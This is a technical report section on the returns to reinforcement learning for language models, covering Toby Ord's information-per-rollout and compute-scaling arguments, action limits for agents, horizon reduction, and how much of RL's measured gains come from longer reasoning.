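### How much information does a reward carry?

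The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that long rollouts make RL extremely inefficient. He measures, in bits, how much information training makes available to the model. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that already predicts text well needs less information to identify the next token, and Ord estimates that it can learn about 3 bits from each one.

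In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit of information per rollout. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that agents working on tasks at the limit of their abilities may use a million tokens per rollout, which would make it about three million times less.

One bit is the maximum, and a model gets it only when it succeeds half of the time. If it succeeds with probability q, the result carries

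$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. For the 500-step task above, this is 0.06 bits at a success rate of 0.7% and 0.41 bits at 8.2%. Long tasks therefore reduce the information in two ways, by adding tokens and by making the result more predictable.

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than that from pretraining text. Rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth much less to a developer than whether a program works.

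RL results make that last objection look serious. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have provided at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were correct, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by more than 60 percentage points. A single bit can have a large effect if it helps select between two habits that affect thousands of problems. The gains from random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* are even harder to explain by counting bits, because those rewards contained no information about correctness.

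The argument is also more about low returns than unpredictable ones. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute as pretraining to deliver the same information, its curve would be further to the right but just as easy to extrapolate. The curve would change shape only if the information per unit of compute changed during the run, for instance because rollouts got longer or the success rate moved away from 50%.

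Ord reconciles the argument with RL's success by suggesting that RL teaches narrow skills deeply but adds little breadth. The small agents fit that suggestion, since they gained 40 or 50 points in one environment and about 3 elsewhere. The trillion-parameter coding model fits it less well because it improved on six outside benchmarks, although all six tested coding.

### Step limits for agents

For agents, developers usually limit the number of actions instead of tokens. There is still little evidence on what happens as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether long-horizon reliability scales at all. But two sets of experiments have varied the action limit while keeping the task and the starting model the same.

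Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained Gemma 3 12B to use websites by having it imitate its own successful rollouts. In an early experiment, the agent with a limit of 5 actions learned quickly, then overfitted and got worse. It often stopped too soon, even when it had more time during testing. With a limit of 20, the agent learned slowly. It first associated reward with actions such as going back or trying random links, which happened to appear in successful rollouts. This is an example of the credit problem, because imitating a whole successful rollout also reinforces its detours.

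They then tried raising the limit in stages from 10 to 30. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and let the limit fall as well as rise. They tested the models on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and BFCL, which tests calls to software functions. The table gives success rates in percent. The low and high limits were 10 and 30 actions in the first two rows, and 15 and 50 in the others.

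| Model and benchmark | Low limit | High limit | Limit adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, WebVoyager | 59.1 | 45.2 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WebArena | 23.8 | 19.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AppWorld | 21.5 | 31.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 66.9 | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AppWorld | 56.6 | 65.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BFCL | 68.8 | 64.1 | 73.6 |

The higher limit helped on AppWorld and hurt on the other three benchmarks. On WebVoyager, the model ended up below the 55.8% it had scored before training. A developer who tuned the limit on BFCL and reused it on AppWorld would have lost about 9 points.

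Results also varied widely between websites. Raising the limit in stages gave the best overall WebVoyager score, but on Amazon it scored 48.3%, compared with 74.1% for a fixed limit of 10. The agent had learned to explore even when the site's own filters would have been enough.

Zhang's team trained separate 7B models with limits from 10 to 80 actions. On AppWorld, the validation score, which counted the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30. Limits between 30 and 60 gave similar scores, though the compute required kept rising. On BFCL, scores were similar for limits between 20 and 50. This doesn't quite fit the table, where a limit of 50 did worse than 15 on BFCL and the researchers reported unstable training with the 7B model.

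The method sets a target limit 10 actions above the length that 90% of recent successful rollouts stayed within, then moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards that target after each update. For example, if the limit is 50 actions and 90% of recent successes took 18 or fewer, the target is 28 and the next limit is 47.8. On AppWorld, this reduced tokens per update by up to 25%.

A schedule that only raises the limit can do badly. When Zhang's team tried the staged method from Shen and colleagues on BFCL, the 7B model scored 55.8%, lower than with either fixed limit. An adaptive limit may improve the return, but it makes the cost of the run harder to predict because nobody knows in advance where the limit will settle.

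Some long tasks also need changes to what the agent can see. *LexiHorizon* (2026) notes that a search agent may run out of room for text before it answers, and so never receive the final reward. Its method allows more text and keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions, but only the most recent tool outputs in full. It also gives a small bonus for using tools, but only in rollouts whose answer earned some reward, so that the agent isn't rewarded for pointless searches.

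### Shortening the horizon and giving credit earlier

Developers can also divide a long task into shorter ones. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this, though it used simulated robots instead of language models. The robots learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so a shortage of new experience couldn't be confused with a shortage of data.

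Four standard methods trained on up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None solved all four of the hardest tasks, and performance often levelled off far below 100%. Every method failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

To find out why, they built a combination-lock task with 256 to 4,096 positions in a row. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent learned to estimate the value of each position from its estimate for the next one. Any error in the next position's estimate passes into the current one, so errors build up with distance from the goal.

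Learning from the estimate 64 positions ahead reduces the number of such handovers in the longest lock from about 4,096 to 64. The 64-step version estimated values more accurately, and its performance fell more slowly as the lock got longer. Changing the learning rate or enlarging the network helped the one-step version little or not at all.

Looking further ahead improved results on many of the robot tasks too. Splitting the agent into a high-level policy that picks subgoals and a low-level policy that reaches them helped on others, including the eight-cube task. Only methods that did both made real progress on all four tasks, and none fully solved all four.

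This doesn't carry over directly to language models. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of intermediate states, so it avoids the build-up of errors in the lock experiment. Long rollouts instead make its learning signal noisy. More rollouts can average out the noise, but they take more compute. The benefit of subgoals may carry over better, and *HiMAC* (2026) splits the work of language-model agents in a similar way, between a planner and an executor.

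Other methods keep the task whole but change when or where the model gets credit. *From Outcomes to Actions* judges individual actions in light of how the rollout turned out. Process rewards also give credit earlier, but they have the labelling and hacking problems already described. *KLong* (2026) raises the time limit in stages because some of its tasks take more than 12 hours, so training on whole tasks from the start would be impractical.

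*h1* gives the clearest measurements of how gradually lengthening the chains of problems helps. Training on chains of up to three problems raised success on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any chains of that length. Training on chains of up to four raised success on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.2%. If all the four-problem chains were equally hard, the share of 16-rollout groups with no success would fall from 33% to 7% by the time training reached that length.

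Shortening a task can also remove the information needed to learn it. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent chooses between two identical-looking corridors, and only one has a prize at the fiftieth step. If a developer cuts the recordings into ten-step segments, no segment contains both the choice and the prize, so no number of segments will show which corridor to take.

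## How much of the measured return comes from longer thinking?

In the best-known comparison, most of the measured return comes from longer thinking, but the share depends on the starting model and on the token limits in training and testing. RL often teaches a model to write more reasoning before it answers, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A higher score after RL can mean that the model reasons better with the same number of tokens, that it uses more tokens, or both.

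Let S₀(t) be the starting model's score when it uses t tokens per answer, and S₁(t) the trained model's. If training lengthens the answers from t₀ to t₁ tokens, the measured gain splits into two parts:

$$S_1(t_1) - S_0(t_0) = [S_1(t_0) - S_0(t_0)] + [S_1(t_1) - S_1(t_0)]$$

The first bracket is the gain at fixed length, and the second is the gain from extra length. The developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

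### Splitting the gain for one model

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) separates the gain from longer output from the gain at fixed length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Outsiders don't know exactly which model Anthropic started from, so Ord assumed it was the version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 released in October 2024. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against output tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a line through them. The older model fell slightly below the line, and that gap is the gain at fixed length. The rise along the line from the older model's output length to Sonnet 3.7's is the gain from longer output.

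| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. If Anthropic had also improved the starting model in other ways, RL would account for even less of the fixed-length gain.

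The split depends on which step is counted first, though. Suppose a starting model scores 20% however many tokens it gets, and the trained model scores 25% with 1,000 tokens and 60% with 30,000. Ord's method counts RL first, so it credits 5 points to RL and 35 to length. If the extra tokens are counted first, they add nothing, and RL gets credit for all 40 points. Most of the gain in this example requires both RL and longer thinking, which Ord accepts when he says that RL "unlocked" the longer reasoning.

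### From two charts to a factor of 10,000

Later that month, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the returns on RL compute with the returns on inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. The argument goes like this:

1. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two panels of AIME scores. One plots them against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a range of about 100 times.
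2. Over that range, more inference raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line has roughly half the slope.
3. With half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes two for inference, or 100 times the compute, and four for RL, or 10,000 times.
4. A chart from the launch of o3 shows o1's training over three tenfold increases and o3's over a fourth. The score rises from about 26% to 88%, which is close to the same slope.
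5. If the rule is right, ten times the RL compute should be worth about three times the inference compute. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1's scores at about a third of the inference cost after roughly ten times as much RL.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, equate 100 times more training compute with about 1,000 times more inference. A gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would therefore take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. This figure is much less certain than the factor of 10,000, because errors in the exchange rates affect the exponent. If 100 times more training compute were equivalent to 300 times more inference, and matching each tenfold increase in inference took 1.5 tenfold increases in RL compute, the answer would be about 5,000.

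Scaling RL still gave a good return for the compute it added at first, because RL started so small. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute and raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

### How much the charts can support

The 100% limit on accuracy has little effect on the factor of 10,000. The table repeats the calculation from Ord's readings of the charts, using a straight line on the accuracy scale and then on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), which has no upper limit.

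| Chart | RL scale-up for 20% to 80%, line in accuracy | RL scale-up for 20% to 80%, line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| o1, 33% to 66% over 100 times the compute | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o3, 26% to 88% over 10,000 times the compute | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

These agree fairly well, but the charts aren't independent, because most of the o3 chart shows o1's training. The factor is also sensitive to the slope. It is 10,000 at 15 points per tenfold increase and 1,000 at 20 points. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 adds little support. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens on two benchmarks, which fits a further tenfold increase in RL compute, but he infers that increase from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

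Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the most careful published objection, which is that the o1 chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axes. Ord had partly addressed the missing numbers in November 2025. His revised post, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a copy of the chart with relative compute labels, which confirm the 100-fold range but don't give the absolute amounts.

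Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms and training tasks have probably made RL's slope steeper since o3. For example, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. This is a good reason not to apply the factor of 10,000 to later models. If OpenAI also improved its algorithms or tasks between o1 and o3, those improvements caused some of the rise in the o3 chart, and the return on compute alone was lower than the chart's slope.

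Another objection is that long reasoning doesn't stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the capability of small, cheap models.

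Readers of Ord's post objected that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. For example, nobody would expect the purely pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4 to match the finished model if given 100 times more inference. Ord agreed about the longer reasoning but said his point was that users then have to pay for it. The exchange rate therefore holds only where the model can already use more tokens.

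Ord has softened his conclusion a little. In the October version, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL, but in the November version he allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. He also conceded that his argument about bits of information per rollout isn't the right kind of argument to explain a flatter slope. Rollouts that get longer during training do flatten the slope and might explain it better, but the charts don't show whether o1's rollouts got longer.

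Even if Ord is right that returns are low, that doesn't show they are hard to predict. His argument depends on scores staying close to a straight line across four tenfold increases in compute, and a curve like that would be easy to forecast.

### Comparisons at equal token limits

Giving both models the same token limit may not separate the two effects, because the limit can favour one model. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, ran a 1.5B base model and two RL-trained versions of it on 1,000 mathematics problems. Unfinished answers count as wrong, and with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 12.2% for one trained model and 2.0% for the other, ProRL.

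Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens halved the base model's share of unfinished answers and cut ProRL's estimated advantage by about 0.7 in log-odds, which is the difference between solving a problem 50% and 67% of the time. Part of RL's apparent gain at 8,000 tokens therefore came from the base model's answers being cut off.

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (*Budget Internalization*, 2026) found that the comparison can even reverse. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, which already reasoned at great length, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout. Rollouts that hit the limit without an answer received no reward. They then tested the model on AIME with different token limits. The table gives AIME accuracy in percent after training on hard competition problems and after training on GSM8K, a set of much easier grade-school problems.

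| Token limit in the test | Before RL | After RL on hard problems | After RL on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 22.7 | 2.8 |
| 8,000 | 9.2 | 50.4 | 20.7 |
| 16,000 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| 32,000 | 65.4 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| 64,000 | 78.8 | 56.5 | 72.0 |

RL on hard problems raised the model's score by 41 points when tested at 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 22 points at 64,000, so a developer who tested only at 8,000 would see only the gain. The reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three models, each trained at two limits with three random seeds. Training on easy problems did less damage, probably because fewer rollouts hit the training limit, so long reasoning was discouraged less.

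To see how much of the gain came from learning to stop in time, Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off the untrained model's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and made it answer. Its AIME score rose by 8.9 points, about a quarter of the 34.8 points that RL with a 4,000-token limit had added at that length. On GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, forcing an answer added 56.2 points, so much of the untrained model's weakness there at short lengths came from not finishing.

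In the reverse test, the researchers removed the trained model's answer and told it to keep thinking, up to four times. Its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit didn't change. The model had lost some of its ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

Shorter reasoning can be worthwhile even when it slightly lowers accuracy. When tested with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model trained with a limit of 8,000 scored 2.2 points lower than the original on GPQA-Diamond, but its average answer shrank from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 1.0 point lower and its average answer shrank from 38,320 tokens to 8,310. A curve of accuracy alone would not show these large reductions in length.

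These results look quite different from Ord's. In his comparison, RL gave a small gain at fixed length and a large one from extra length. Here, RL gave a large gain at short lengths and removed most of the benefit of longer ones. Sonnet's presumed starting model gave short answers, while Qwen3.5-4B already gave long ones, so RL had much less room to improve Qwen3.5-4B by lengthening its answers.

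At very short lengths, the gain may be small even with training designed for them. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in each prompt and used the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. At about 750 tokens per answer, this model averaged 41.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for a non-reasoning model of the same size. A variant that treated the target as a maximum reached 46.2%. This doesn't isolate RL, since the reasoning model had also learned from a stronger model's solutions.

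Thinking can hurt performance when the token budget is small. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that with fewer than about 3,000 tokens, a reasoning model did better without its usual thinking stage. At around 3,500 tokens, pass@1 was higher with thinking.

### Changing the link between length and accuracy

Some of the extra length in RL has little to do with accuracy. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, reports that the model used more and more tokens on problems it could already solve. The paper attributes this partly to a form of GRPO whose loss favours longer responses.

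A penalty on length can remove some of this waste. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers while penalising thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its performance improved further. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for the compression phase, so it isn't clear whether scores rose or held steady. Someone who had extrapolated rollout length from the first phase would have overestimated the number of tokens used in the second.

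Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested length penalties of different strengths under otherwise matched conditions. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 with over 12,000 tokens per answer. With the best penalty, it scored 24.7% with about 6,600. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the penalised run, with its shorter answers, probably used less training compute too. The unpenalised version of Qwen3-1.7B, however, did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

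As answers grew longer, individual attempts varied more, but the model's most common answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. A developer who takes a majority vote over many answers could therefore prefer the model that writes longer answers, while one who samples a single answer should prefer the model that writes shorter ones.

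The simplest length penalty is a hard limit. *DLER* (2025) gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed length and reports state-of-the-art accuracy for the tokens used. Nearly the same rule made Qwen3.5-4B worse at 64,000 tokens, which is a reason to test models trained this way well above their training limit.

Training with several limits may avoid the problem. The Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run of over 100 million rollouts in which each prompt came with an effort setting that controlled the token budget, and the reward included a length penalty. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, later checkpoints scored higher than the pre-RL model at comparable output lengths, and their scores kept rising with effort up to higher settings. At the top setting, the score was 35% when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end.

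RL therefore improved both parts of the return in this case. But these are the developer's own figures, and the team added harder software tasks between those two checkpoints, so compute alone may not explain the last 6 points. Beam also differs from Qwen3.5-4B in too many ways for the comparison to show that the varied budgets preserved Beam's ability to use more tokens.

### What a returns curve has to report

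A fair curve requires the RL compute used so far, the average number of tokens per answer, and the score at several fixed token limits. The starting model should be tested at the same limits. Zavidnyi and colleagues likewise recommend reporting accuracy and output length at several token limits. In their experiment, limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens would have been enough to reveal the reversal. A forecaster can then fit a separate curve against training compute at each limit, instead of one curve that mixes better reasoning with longer answers.

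The curve should also come with the length limit used in training and the share of answers that hit the limit in each test. Without that share, readers can't tell a model that reasons badly from one that didn't finish. Forcing an answer at the limit helps distinguish the two cases, as it did on GPQA-Diamond.

When a score depends on more than one attempt, the token count should include all of them. Sixteen answers of 4,000 tokens use as many tokens as one answer of 64,000, so plotting a pass@16 score against the length of a single answer would leave out most of the tokens used.
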